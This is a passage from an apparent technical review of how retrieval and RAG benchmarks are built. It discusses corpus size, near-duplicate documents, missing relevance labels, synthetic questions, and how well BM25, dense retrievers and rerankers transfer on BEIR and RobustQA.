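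The best way to split documents into passages can depend on the measure. In *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking*, Allu, Kedia and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on their own small benchmark of 786 questions about four fictional organisations: a bank, a car maker, a university and a technology firm. In the older method, a language model rewrites each file as a series of passages. In their method, the model only decides which paragraphs belong together and leaves the wording unchanged. The new method raised the share of relevant passages among the top three from 0.55 to 0.71 but lowered nDCG@3 from 0.88 to 0.83, so anyone who reported only nDCG would have concluded that the older method was better. The researchers prefer the new method's higher precision, but they work for the company that developed it.

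### Corpus size

A retriever has fewer chances to go wrong in a small corpus. Measuring the effect of corpus size requires adding documents while keeping the questions the same. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a corpus from *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026). *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* had used language models to write roughly 500,000 chat messages, emails, tickets and other documents of a fictional company.

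Wang and colleagues built 28 versions of the corpus, each containing every document in the previous one. The smallest has 1,144 documents, including every document needed to answer the 500 questions and several hundred misleading ones, such as documents on the right topic with an outdated figure. The larger versions add only ordinary background documents. The same language model wrote all the answers, and another graded them for correctness and completeness.

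With BM25, the score fell from 74.7 in the smallest version to 50.5 in the full corpus of 511,959 documents. With a dense retriever, it fell from 58.1 to 29.9. With an agent, a language model that lists, searches and opens files without an index, it fell from 77.4 to 30.7. The agent beat BM25 in the smallest versions but trailed it in every version above roughly 10 million tokens. A benchmark builder who stopped at 2,000 documents would therefore have recommended the wrong system for a large company. The result comes from one synthetic company, a fairly small embedding model, and an agent limited to 80 model calls per question, a limit it reached on 31% of the questions at full size.

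This supports the objection to *MultiReQA*'s small pools. Its version of Natural Questions has 22,118 candidate sentences, while Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever searched 21 million passages. Thakur and colleagues add that small pools favour dense retrieval over keyword matching. That fits the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which the dense system kept about half its original score and BM25 kept about two-thirds. But the advantage can't have been decisive in *MultiReQA*, because BM25 still ranked the right sentence first more often than the neural models on all three test-only tasks.

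More documents don't always have this effect. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, expanded its corpus from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million by adding general web pages. BM25's scores rose, probably because a larger corpus gives better estimates of how rare each word is. The dense retrievers' scores fell, but the order of the systems stayed the same. Some of that fall is an artefact, because nobody had judged the added pages and each one counted as irrelevant even if it helped.

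The kind of document added may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues added more documents from the same company, which mention the same projects and people, whereas most general web pages have little to do with any given question. *FormBench* (2026), a benchmark of patents on chemical formulations, is closer to the company case. When its distractor passages increased from about 23,000 to 749,000, nDCG@10 fell from 0.497 to 0.235 for one commercial embedding model and from 0.341 to 0.063 for another. The three experiments were separate and used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the number of documents resembling the right one seems to matter more than the total number of documents.

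### One index or several

Han and colleagues give each domain its own index, as do Thakur and colleagues in *BEIR*. For a finance question, the retriever therefore searches only finance documents, as if someone had already chosen the right collection, whereas a company may well have one search box for all its documents.

Dua and colleagues measured the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 100. Their pooled index lowered this share by 15 points for Spider on Natural Questions, but had more mixed effects on their other datasets.

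| Questions | Spider, own corpus | Spider, pooled | BM25, own corpus | BM25, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (quiz clues) | 71.9 | 57.7 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Quasar-T (trivia) | 42.3 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Quasar-S (software) | 54.7 | 62.8 | 83.1 | 84.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 41.9 | 43.4 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| CliCR (case reports) | 24.8 | 24.7 | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| NewsQA (news) | 9.6 | 12.1 | 51.3 | 37.5 |
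| COLIEE (Japanese statutes) | 62.4 | 0 | 82.6 | 61.5 |

Without the statutes, Spider improves by about two points on average. Pooling adds distractors, but it also adds passages that contain the answer. For the trivia questions, the retriever originally searched Reddit posts, and Wikipedia is presumably a better source. Some of these gains could also come from passages that match the answer's wording by accident.

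The statutes are different for two reasons. Their corpus has only about 1,000 documents, which are mixed with tens of millions of others in the pooled index. Dua and colleagues also accepted only the original passage as correct, because most of the answers are "yes" or "no". Spider's drop to zero is real, but the same rule might have produced losses on other datasets too.

Adding documents can also hurt retrieval in small collections. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, studied a chatbot at Wyoming's transport department, whose 1,128 documents include design manuals, crash reports and budgets. They took 32 questions with known source documents and added other documents at random. As the index grew from 54 documents to all 1,128, the share of the top ten passages that came from the source documents fell from 76% to 28%. The share of source documents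 found fell less, from 98% to 75%.

They also measured which categories crowd out which. For a question about category c, their dilution score is

δ = 1 − P_global / P_scoped

where P_global is the share of the top passages that belong to c when the system searches everything, and P_scoped is the same share when it searches only c. P_scoped is essentially 1, so δ is the share of results from other categories. It was 0.53 for the design manual, which makes up 1.6% of all passages, and 0.10 for the construction manual, which makes up 7.5%. Crash reports account for 2% of the documents but 35% of the passages, because they are so long. A similar measure showed the same tendency for small categories in the collections of six other states, although in California it appeared only when Subedi and colleagues grouped the text by section.

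Searching only the right category would solve this if the system could always identify it. Subedi and colleagues tried this approach on nine public sources by first assigning each question to one of them. Correct answers fell from 78.2% to 56.4%, because a question sent to the wrong source could not be answered correctly. Combining results from the most likely sources with results from the whole index gave 82.7%. On the transport questions, no form of restriction significantly improved the answers. Scores from separately indexed domains therefore leave out the errors that a real system will sometimes make in choosing a collection.

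### Near-duplicates in company, legal and patent collections

Wikipedia normally has one article per subject, but a company's annual report repeats much of the previous year's, and patents in one field describe the same materials in almost the same words. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) measured this repetition in four collections and used them to build the RedQA benchmark. The finance collection consists of annual reports by six American technology companies for 2023 and 2024. The legal collection contains six titles of the United States Code, and the patent collection contains 50 patents from five technical areas. The fourth collection, included for comparison, consists of random passages from Wikipedia. Each collection has between 3,200 and 4,100 passages of up to 512 tokens.

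They distinguish similarity from redundancy. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of two passages, over all possible pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.) Redundancy is the share of facts that another passage also states, and takes several steps to compute:

1. A language model breaks each passage into single facts, such as "NVIDIA purchases memory from SK Hynix Inc."
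2. The model discards incomplete or trivial facts and ranks the rest, and the top three from each passage go forward.
3. For each of these, an embedding search finds facts in other passages with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.
4. The language model decides whether any of them states the same thing.

In the finance collection, 3,819 of 6,040 facts had an equivalent elsewhere, a redundancy of 63.2%. The last column below shows how often the retriever Qwen3-8B found every fact needed to answer a question in its top ten passages. Any passage stating the same fact counted as correct.

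| Collection | Redundancy (%) | Similarity (%) | All facts found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 63.2 | 35.1 | 47.4 |
| Patents | 49.7 | 29.0 | 63.1 |
| Law | 25.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 | 8.8 | 88.7 |

Retrieval gets worse as similarity rises, but not as redundancy rises. Law has the least redundancy of the three specialised collections and the worst retrieval. Cho and Lee suggest that the retriever mixes up similar passages, while repeated facts give it more than one chance to succeed. This is plausible, but three specialised collections would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and law differs from finance in many ways besides similarity.

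Most of the loss in retrieval performance occurs on questions that need several facts. For finance questions that need only one, Qwen3-8B found it 90.1% of the time. For those that need four, it found all of them only 8.5% of the time, compared with 66.4% on Wikipedia. This measure is strict because it requires all four facts, and the retriever still found 57.8% of the individual facts for these finance questions. If it found each one independently at that rate, it would find all four about 11% of the time, close to the actual 8.5%. Cho and Lee attribute the failures to passages that repeat one fact and fill the top ten, leaving no room for the others.

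The contrast with Wikipedia is probably due partly to sampling. A few thousand passages drawn at random from millions will seldom include two about the same thing, whereas two consecutive reports from the same company are bound to overlap. A sample of Wikipedia articles about one football club would surely have shown more than 1.4% redundancy. The comparison still matters for benchmark design, because the finance domain of *BEIR* and *RobustQA* comes from FiQA, which Cho and Lee found to have low similarity and redundancy, like Natural Questions. A good score on FiQA is therefore weak evidence of good performance on annual reports, although both count as finance.

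Companies can rarely publish their internal files, which would be the obvious test. Sun and colleagues therefore compared the synthetic company in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* with the internal documents of their employer, the software firm Onyx. They measured how similar each document is to its ten nearest neighbours, which reflects what confuses a retriever better than an average over all pairs does. The figure was 0.83 for both companies and 0.69 for the web documents of *BrowseComp-Plus*. Corpus size could account for some of this gap, because documents in larger collections tend to have closer neighbours.

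The synthetic company is less realistic in its range of subjects. Documents from different topic clusters had an average similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.36 at Onyx, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the language model's difficulty in writing believable off-topic material. The model also tends to repeat itself. When they asked it for 100 documents given only a description of the company, more than 40% were very similar to another document in the set. They reduced the repetition by assigning narrow topics in advance, then deliberately added near-duplicates with altered facts and moved some files to the wrong folders.

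## Collecting questions, relevance labels and reference answers

Besides documents, a benchmark needs questions, relevance labels that record which passages help answer them, and reference answers. Scores depend a good deal on who supplies these. For example, someone who has just read a passage tends to ask about it in the passage's own words, which makes the passage easy to find with a keyword search.

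### Who asks the questions

People who type a question into a search engine or post it on a forum usually don't know the answer. Search questions, like those in Natural Questions and MS MARCO, tend to be short. Forum users write for other people and more often want reasons, advice or opinions. *RobustQA* takes five domains from LoTTE, which contains both kinds of question. The BRIGHT benchmark takes some of its questions from StackExchange. According to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), BRIGHT's annotators followed the links in good answers to these questions and marked passages from the linked pages as relevant. These passages may share few words with the question, since they only have to support the answer.

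Experts who write questions for a benchmark often have the answer in front of them. BioASQ's experts worked from PubMed documents and wrote yes-or-no, factoid, list and summary questions. Han and colleagues kept only the factoid and list questions for *RobustQA*, because short spans can answer them. This choice partly explains why BioASQ resembles Natural Questions in question type and answer length.

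Trivia writers also know the answer, and they add details that identify it. One SearchQA clue is "magic-making mickey mouse movie of 1940". SearchQA's clues average 14.5 words, compared with 9.2 for questions in Natural Questions, and its documents are snippets that Google returned. Both probably help explain why even BM25 did so well on SearchQA.

*Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) shows how much a question writer's knowledge of the documents can affect retrieval scores. The task was to find the right skill description for an AI agent. On 37 queries that the system's author wrote while reading the descriptions, keyword search and a hybrid of keyword and dense search both reached a hit@5 of 0.946. On 117 queries that avoided echoing the descriptions, keyword search scored 0.504 and the hybrid 0.735, a 23-point difference that the first set did not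 show. BioASQ's experts also worked from documents, so some of BM25's advantage there may also come from questions that echo the documents' wording.

| Source of questions | Examples | Does the asker know the answer? | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Natural Questions, MS MARCO | No | Short questions, often about facts |
| Forum posts | FiQA, part of LoTTE, BRIGHT | No | More advice and reasons, less shared wording |
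| Domain experts | BioASQ | Usually | Technical terms that match the documents |
| Trivia writers | SearchQA | Yes | Many identifying details |
| Language models | RedQA | Yes, from the source text | Long, specific questions that the corpus can answer |

### Marking answers in RobustQA

For six of *RobustQA*'s eight domains, Han and colleagues started with questions that had relevance labels but no marked answers. An annotator saw a question with its relevant documents and worked through each document in three steps:

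1. Discard the passage if the original label was wrong, if the question was too ambiguous to judge, or if no precise span answered it.
2. Otherwise, mark up to three spans that answer the question. A span had to be an exact copy from one place in the passage, and it couldn't be a web address or the whole passage.
3. Keep each span short by leaving out explanations and incidental details such as time and place.

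The benchmark excludes questions that were left without any span. This probably removed some of the questions that are hardest to answer briefly, which are also the least like those in Natural Questions.

Each span counts as a separate reference answer, so a question with three spans in each of two documents has six. Questions average 6.0 reference answers in technology, 3.0 in finance and 1.8 in Natural Questions. A system's score comes from the reference its answer matches best, so it has more chances of a good match on a technology question. The references can also contradict each other. More than 200 questions have one reference answer that begins with "yes" and another that begins with "no", and a system can score well with either.

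For quality control, the research team checked a random 10% of the annotations. If fewer than 90% of those were valid, the annotators had to redo the work until a sample passed. A weak batch can still pass by chance. For example, if 85% of the annotations in a batch of 500 are valid, a sample of 50 will reach the threshold about one time in five.

More than 20 professional annotators worked on the data, but because of the cost only one annotated each question, so Han and colleagues couldn't measure inter-annotator agreement. They argue that the 90% threshold ensures good quality, but it only shows that most spans are acceptable. Another annotator might have chosen quite different spans, especially for a "why" question. Without a second set of annotations, nobody knows what token F1 a careful person would reach on the finance questions, or how much of a system's shortfall comes from its errors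 rather than from differences in how people choose spans.

### Merging the spans into one answer

The reference answers in *RAG-QA Arena* form a dataset called Long-form RobustQA (LFRQA). For each question, Han and colleagues showed annotators the relevant documents with the earlier spans highlighted. The annotators had to combine all the spans into one coherent answer and cite the supporting documents after every sentence. They could also add other useful information from the documents. In the answer about going public, the sentence on raising money cites the second and third documents, and the sentence on employees' options cites the first. The citations let auditors check where the information came from and are removed before answers are compared.

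The audit again covered 10% of each batch, with a 90% threshold. An answer failed if it left out a span or other clearly relevant information, included something irrelevant, read badly or had a wrong or missing citation. About 65% of the finished answers use at least two documents, and 4.9% use ten or more. Merging also lets the annotators reconcile contradictions. For example, when forum users disagreed about whether English readers would understand "schadenfreude", the written answer explained that most adults wouldn't but a few professional groups might.

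The biomedical answers didn't need new annotation because BioASQ already included written "ideal answers". These average 30 words, compared with 69 for finance and about 100 for technology. SearchQA had only short answers, and so much of the text in its documents is replaced by "..." that the researchers couldn't build longer answers from it. They therefore dropped SearchQA, leaving seven domains.

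Han and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the annotator. They gave it a similar task for 100 questions, and their language specialists compared the results with the human answers.

| Annotator | Completeness (%) | Citation accuracy (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 90.8 | 88.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 65.5 | 35.2 |

They concluded that human annotation was necessary. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their work had to pass an audit for completeness and citations, whereas GPT-4 worked from a prompt. It is also a 2024 result for a model now far behind the best, so it is weak evidence of how well a language model could do this task today.

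The LFRQA annotators saw only documents that already had a relevance label, so the reference answers leave out any useful document that the original labelling missed. Han and colleagues nevertheless describe the answers as a summary of all the relevant information in the corpus.

### Passages that nobody judged

Because no one can read millions of documents for every question, benchmark builders normally run some retrieval systems, pool their top results and ask people to judge only those. Everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant. If keyword systems filled the pool, a dense retriever gets no credit for finding a good passage that is worded differently from the question. Thakur and colleagues cite as examples BioASQ, whose builders found candidates by matching terms, and a collection of tweets for which seven of the eight search techniques relied on keywords.

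*BEIR* measured the effect of missing relevance labels on TREC-COVID, one of its datasets, which has 50 queries about Covid-19 research. The documents judged for TREC-COVID came from the many systems that took part in a competition, so its labels should have been less biased than most. *BEIR* first counted the "holes", documents in a system's top ten that no one had judged. Annotators then judged 980 missing query-document pairs under the original guidelines, without knowing which system had retrieved each document. ANCE and TAS-B in the table are dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO.

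| Retriever | Holes in the top ten (%) | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4 | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| BM25 with reranker | 1.6 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| ColBERT | 12.4 | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| ANCE | 14.4 | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B | 31.8 | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| DPR | 30.6 | 0.332 | 0.445 |

ANCE was just behind BM25 with the original labels and moved well ahead with the added judgements. But missing labels don't explain all of the dense retrievers' failures. TAS-B and DPR had the most unjudged documents in their results, and the new judgements closed only about a third of their gap to BM25.

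Better retrievers may make the problem worse, because they find more good passages that the original systems missed. *Rank1* (2025) reports that, on the TREC DL19 test set, 70.6% of the unjudged passages in the top ten of an older reranker, RankLLaMA, were relevant, compared with 86.8% for the paper's new reranker. The team judged its own system's results, so an independent check would be useful, but the paper also mentions many similar problems in *BEIR*.

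Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, ran four retrievers of increasing strength on 858 questions from conversations and examined the cases where none of a retriever's top five documents had a relevance label. Such documents can still answer the question. For a question about why glucose meters detect only glucose, one retrieved document explains that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose, yet the benchmark counts it as irrelevant. A generator would therefore lose credit for using this document to answer correctly and gain credit for declining.

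A language model that checked the documents' content found the answer in 28% of these supposedly hopeless cases for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. The model could have counted answers that weren't there, so Kochergin and Konovalov ran several checks. For three of the retrievers, they gave the documents to a small language model, which answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly where the first model had found an answer and 23% to 30% where it hadn't. A stronger model that wasn't shown the labels also found more answers with better retrievers, although its figures were less extreme. For one of the stronger retrievers, 41% of the overlooked answers were in documents that the benchmark builders had picked as misleading examples for the same question.

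Missing labels can also put keyword search at a disadvantage. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a benchmark of long documents in which the same fact can appear on several pages but only one is labelled. On 46 affected questions, BM25 ranked a correct page first 19.6% of the time under the original labels and 43.5% when every page with the fact counted as correct. ColQwen2, a retriever that works from images of the pages, rose from 43.5% to 56.5%, so its lead over BM25 shrank by almost half. *RedQA*'s broader labels are meant to prevent this distortion.

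### Passages that only contain the right words

Karpukhin and colleagues and Dua and colleagues count a passage as a success if it contains the wording of the reference answer. This avoids the problem of missing labels but produces false matches. One of Dua and colleagues' questions asks for the name of the president's office in the White House, and the reference answer is "oval". A passage about a tunnel from the Oval Office to the East Wing counts as a success, even without identifying whose office that is.

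A retrieved passage can contain the text of the reference answer without answering the question. To see how often this happens, 50 cases were sampled from each target dataset in which the retrieved passages contained that text but the reader got the question wrong. In about 65% of them, the passage didn't answer the question. In the others, the reader had failed to understand it.

The 65% rate of false hits comes only from questions that the reader got wrong, so it doesn't apply to all hits. If the reader fails on half of the hits, about a third of all hits are false, plus any false hits on questions it answered correctly anyway. String matching can also be too strict. Short answers like "oval" appear in many passages, but a nine-word span from a finance post is unlikely to appear verbatim in any other post. Matching on such a long answer would accept little besides the labelled passage and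 would again count good passages with different wording as wrong.

### Questions written by language models

Language models can write questions for a new collection at very little cost, but many of the questions need filtering. For *RedQA*, Cho and Lee had GPT-5 choose related facts and write several versions of a question that requires all of them. A smaller model then checked that each version

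- makes sense without referring to the document's structure,
- doesn't give away the answer,
- needs exactly the chosen facts,
- is clear, and
- has a definite answer that the facts support.

Cho and Lee discarded any version that failed a check. The model ranked the rest separately on four qualities, including fluency and how naturally the facts connect, and each version's score was the sum of 1/rank over the four. A version that came first twice, second once and fourth once would score 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.75. Cho and Lee used ranks because a language model's confidence scores aren't comparable from one quality to another.

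Eight researchers checked 240 of the filter's decisions on questions. Of the 120 questions it had rejected, 59 were fine, which wastes questions but does little harm. Of the 120 it had accepted, 12 were flawed, so perhaps one question in ten has a logical fault even after strict filtering.

Some filters introduce their own bias. ARES, an evaluation framework, keeps a question only if searching with it retrieves its source document. This removes unclear questions, but presumably also clear ones whose source document is hard to retrieve. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compares human and synthetic questions without this filter, and systems still consistently scored higher on the synthetic ones.

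Models may also repeat questions from their training data. In *Generative Benchmarking*, Hong, Troynikov and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet documents from existing benchmarks and asked it to write a question about each. For a passage on the film *Deliverance*, it wrote "Where was the film Deliverance shot?", while the original question was "Where was the movie Deliverance filmed?" In an English Wikipedia dataset, about 12% of the new questions were identical or nearly identical to the originals.

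### How synthetic questions differ from real ones

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared synthetic questions with real ones for a student chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the chatbot's documents, and a survey collected 322 that students had recently needed answered. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8 and could be as short as "Timetable?". Almost half of the students' questions couldn't be answered from any single page, often because they needed live or personal information. The synthetic set had no such questions, so it couldn't test whether the chatbot declines when it should.

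On the 165 student questions that had a source page, three retrieval set-ups had a hit@5 of 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 on the synthetic questions. On the synthetic questions, a hybrid of keyword and dense search beat dense search alone, by 0.896 to 0.849. On the students' questions, the hybrid scored 0.527 and dense search 0.545, a difference of three questions, and the hybrid took 1.7 times as long. A developer who relied on the synthetic questions would have chosen a slower system with no gain in accuracy on the students' questions.

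The students' questions aren't an ideal test of retrieval either. They concentrate on so few pages that always returning the five most popular ones would score 0.545, the same as the best retriever.

When writing queries, language models also use terms that a real searcher wouldn't know yet. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of why someone is searching. One described a friend's worry about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for the disease's symptoms in humans, but one model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Across 77,004 generated queries, about 7.4% of the meaningful terms were flagged because they appeared in relevant documents but in neither the description nor any human query. Two of the five prompts deliberately showed the model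 material from relevant documents, which raises the average, though benchmark builders commonly do the same. Human checkers agreed with only about two-thirds of the flagged terms.

Telling the models to avoid such terms reduced the problem, and filtering the queries afterwards removed 99% of the flagged cases. These terms strongly affected some individual searches but explained less than 2% of the variation in overall evaluation results, so length and choice of topic may matter more.

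### Whether synthetic questions rank systems correctly

A developer who only wants to choose the best system can accept scores that are too high, as long as the order is right. To check the order, researchers test the same systems on human-written and synthetic questions and compare the two rankings, often with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

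Van Elburg and colleagues compared system rankings from synthetic and human benchmarks on two public datasets and two from a software company. For four retrieval settings, Kendall's tau averaged 0.84 with one word-overlap measure and 0.67 with another. Four settings form only six pairs, so a single disagreement lowers tau to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The settings also differed mainly in how many passages they returned, and more was usually better, so the ranking was easy to reproduce. For five answer generators, agreement was much lower and sometimes negative. The researchers suspect that the synthetic questions pose a different kind of task and that their style suits some models. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and answers, and three of the five generators were also OpenAI models. The human benchmark isn't entirely neutral either, because an expert produced the company datasets' reference answers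 by editing a model's output.

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, found such favouritism in retrieval, using the systems and 82 queries from a 2023 search competition. People wrote 51 of the queries, and GPT-4 or the older model T5 wrote the other 31. Systems mostly scored higher on the synthetic queries, and systems that used GPT-4 gained an advantage when GPT-4 wrote the queries or the relevance labels. The overall ranking of systems still agreed moderately to strongly with the ranking from human data, but with so few queries, this is weak evidence about the order of systems with similar scores.

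Hong and colleagues report that five embedding models ranked in the same order on original and generated questions. On English Wikipedia, the share of questions with the right document in first place ranged from 0.772 to 0.897 with the original questions and from 0.830 to 0.910 with the generated ones. Because the differences were smaller with generated questions, a test that uses them may need more questions to separate similar systems. All five models were dense, whereas the student chatbot's misleading result came from adding keyword search. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) sets up a more demanding comparison, with 22 keyword, dense and language-model retrievers per language, which gives 231 pairs of retrievers to compare in each language.

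Real examples seem to help models write more realistic questions. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), experts judging queries for scientific papers mostly saw no difference in realism between those written by humans and those a model wrote with human examples. They preferred both to queries a model wrote without examples. For a technical support bot, Hong and colleagues filtered out documents that users would be unlikely to ask about, then gave the model example queries. Retrieval scores on the resulting questions were close to those on real ones. Both methods need real questions to imitate, which a developer with a new collection may not have.

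## How retrievers perform on unfamiliar collections

Around 2020, a dense retriever trained on MS MARCO or Natural Questions normally beat BM25 easily on test questions from the same dataset. *BEIR* showed in 2021 that much of this lead disappeared when the documents and questions differed from the training data. Many newer retrievers do beat BM25 on unfamiliar collections, but their lead varies widely between collections.

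### BEIR's results in 2021

Thakur and colleagues tested ten systems on MS MARCO and 18 other datasets. The table shows nine of them, all trained on MS MARCO except BM25 and DPR. The last column compares each system's average nDCG@10 on the 18 datasets with BM25's.

| System | How it ranks | MS MARCO (nDCG@10) | Other 18 datasets, against BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keywords | 0.228 | |
| DeepCT | Keywords with learned weights | 0.296 | -27.9% |
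| SPARTA | Learned weights for each token | 0.351 | -20.3% |
| docT5query | BM25, on documents with added questions | 0.338 | +1.6% |
| DPR | One vector per passage | 0.177 | -47.7% |
| ANCE | One vector per passage | 0.388 | -7.4% |
| TAS-B | One vector per passage | 0.408 | -2.8% |
| ColBERT | One vector per token | 0.401 | +2.5% |
| BM25 with reranker | Reads question and passage together | 0.413 | +11% |

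The neural systems trained on MS MARCO beat BM25 on that dataset by 7 to 18 points on a 100-point scale. DPR, which was trained on four question-answering datasets instead, lost to BM25 there. Among the other 18 datasets, DPR beat BM25 only on Natural Questions, which was part of its training data.

ColBERT beat BM25 on nine of the 18 datasets, and its small average lead depends on Natural Questions, where it scored 0.524 to BM25's 0.329. Without that dataset, its average would be slightly below BM25's. Natural Questions consists of search-engine queries, as does ColBERT's training set, MS MARCO, so it was probably one of the datasets more similar to the training data.

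The reranker's lead is more consistent, since it beat BM25 on 16 of the 18 datasets. Both exceptions involve retrieving arguments, a very different task from answering web searches. The reranker scored only 0.004 lower than BM25 on ArguAna, but on Touché-2020 it lowered the score from 0.367 to 0.271.

The systems that transferred best also needed much more time or storage than BM25. With a million documents, reranking took 450 milliseconds per query on a graphics processor and 6.1 seconds without one, compared with 20 milliseconds for BM25. ColBERT needed about 900 gigabytes to index BioASQ's 15 million abstracts, and BM25 needed 18.

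### RobustQA and the choice of training data

For *RobustQA*, Han and colleagues tested seven retrievers on Natural Questions and on eight domains with different documents and, in most cases, different kinds of questions and answers. The table shows hit@5 in percent for six of them.

| Retriever | Trained on | Natural Questions | Eight-domain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Natural Questions | 72.24 | 39.85 |
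| Atlas-xxl | Broad text, then Natural Questions | 70.25 | 55.20 |
| ColBERTv2 | MS MARCO | 66.51 | 62.79 |
| BM25 with reranker | Natural Questions | 66.23 | 54.89 |
| BM25 with reranker | MS MARCO | 60.01 | 61.62 |
| BM25 | Nothing | 45.01 | 48.06 |

DPR has the best score on Natural Questions and the worst average elsewhere. The two rerankers give cleaner evidence about training data, because they use the same base model and rerank the same BM25 results. Training on Natural Questions instead of MS MARCO gained 6.22 points at home and lost 6.73 in the new domains. (The published domain scores of the reranker trained on Natural Questions actually average 55.91, not 54.89, which makes the loss 5.7 points.)

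The loss varies widely between collections. The reranker trained on Natural Questions was 4.8 points better on SearchQA and about equal on biomedicine (BioASQ) and writing, but it was 9 to 11 points worse on finance, lifestyle, recreation, technology and science. Most questions in SearchQA and BioASQ, like those in Natural Questions, call for a short name or phrase, whereas forum users often want reasons or advice. So the reranker seems to have learned what a factual answer looks like, and this carried over to biomedical abstracts but not to most forum posts. The writing forum doesn't fit this explanation, although its vocabulary is unusually close to that of Natural Questions.

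Han and colleagues attribute MS MARCO's advantage to its size and diversity. The datasets differ in both, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of diversity.

### Why hit@5 is not comparable across collections

BM25's score rises from 45.01 on Natural Questions to 48.06 on the new domains. BM25 was not trained on Natural Questions, so the increase must come from differences between the tests. Retrievers search 21 million passages for each question from Natural Questions but 105,777 for each finance question, about 200 times fewer. Technology questions have 6.0 reference answers on average, compared with 1.8 in Natural Questions, so more passages are likely to count as correct.

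The number of passages and the number of answers per question don't fully explain the scores. SearchQA has 13.8 million passages and one answer per question, yet BM25 reaches 76%, helped by clues full of identifying details. BM25 reaches only 35% on Finance, which has the smallest collection. There is no obvious way to predict hit@5 from the number of passages, the number of answers and the wording of the questions.

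Han and colleagues point out that the best average on the new domains is 9.45 points below the best score on Natural Questions. This gap is a poor measure of lost robustness because it compares ColBERTv2 on the new domains with DPR on Natural Questions. ColBERTv2's own score fell by only 3.7 points, and even that drop depends on both how well the retriever transfers and how the tests differ in difficulty.

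### BM25 as a yardstick for each corpus

BM25's score on a corpus is a rough measure of how hard that corpus is to search. For a retriever R and a corpus c, one can therefore compute

lead(R, c) = hit@5 of R on c − hit@5 of BM25 on c

and compare the lead on the target domain with the lead on the source domain. The table applies this to the scores that Han and colleagues published.

| Corpus | BM25 (%) | DPR | Reranker, Natural Questions | Reranker, MS MARCO | ColBERTv2 |
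|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 45.0 | +27.2 | +21.2 | +15.0 | +21.5 |
| SearchQA | 76.0 | -1.9 | +7.3 | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| Writing | 61.1 | -8.3 | +11.4 | +11.9 | +14.3 |
| Lifestyle | 50.9 | -4.2 | +6.9 | +18.1 | +18.2 |
| Recreation | 47.6 | -9.6 | +7.2 | +16.8 | +17.5 |
| Biomedicine | 45.0 | -13.0 | +14.7 | +14.4 | +16.2 |
| Finance | 35.2 | -7.7 | +6.8 | +15.6 | +15.3 |
| Technology | 34.4 | -13.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +16.4 |
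| Science | 34.4 | -7.9 | +3.9 | +14.2 | +17.5 |

BM25 scores 45.01 on both Natural Questions and biomedicine, so the two are equally hard for keyword search. DPR falls from 72.24 on Natural Questions to 32.00 on biomedicine, while ColBERTv2 falls only from 66.51 to 61.25. This is about as close as the benchmark comes to a matched comparison, and it leaves little doubt that DPR transferred badly.

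ColBERTv2 leads BM25 by about 15 points on both writing and finance, so most of the gap between its hit@5 scores on the two domains (75.4% on writing and 50.5% on finance) comes from finance being harder to search. On SearchQA, every retriever scores high and none leads by much, so that domain is little help in comparing them.

BM25's own score limits how large a lead in points can be, though. On SearchQA, no retriever could have beaten it by more than 24 points. Another option is to divide the lead by the share of questions that BM25 missed. This gives ColBERTv2 37% on writing and 24% on finance, so writing again looks easier for it. Neither measure is the correct one, and it helps to report BM25's score alongside any lead.

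BM25's score depends on how many words the questions share with the documents, so it isn't a neutral measure of difficulty either. For *FreshStack*, the benchmark of programming questions, Thakur and colleagues searched the same code repositories once with the users' questions and once with the key facts from the accepted answers. They scored the results with α-nDCG@10, a version of nDCG that gives less credit to passages repeating the same facts. Averaged over the five topics, BM25 rose from 0.218 with the questions to 0.488 with the key facts, while the commercial embedding model Voyage-large-2 rose only from 0.289 to 0.403. BM25 went from the worst of four retrievers to the best. A large lead over BM25 can therefore mean that a retriever handles a new subject well, or just that the questions share few words with the documents.

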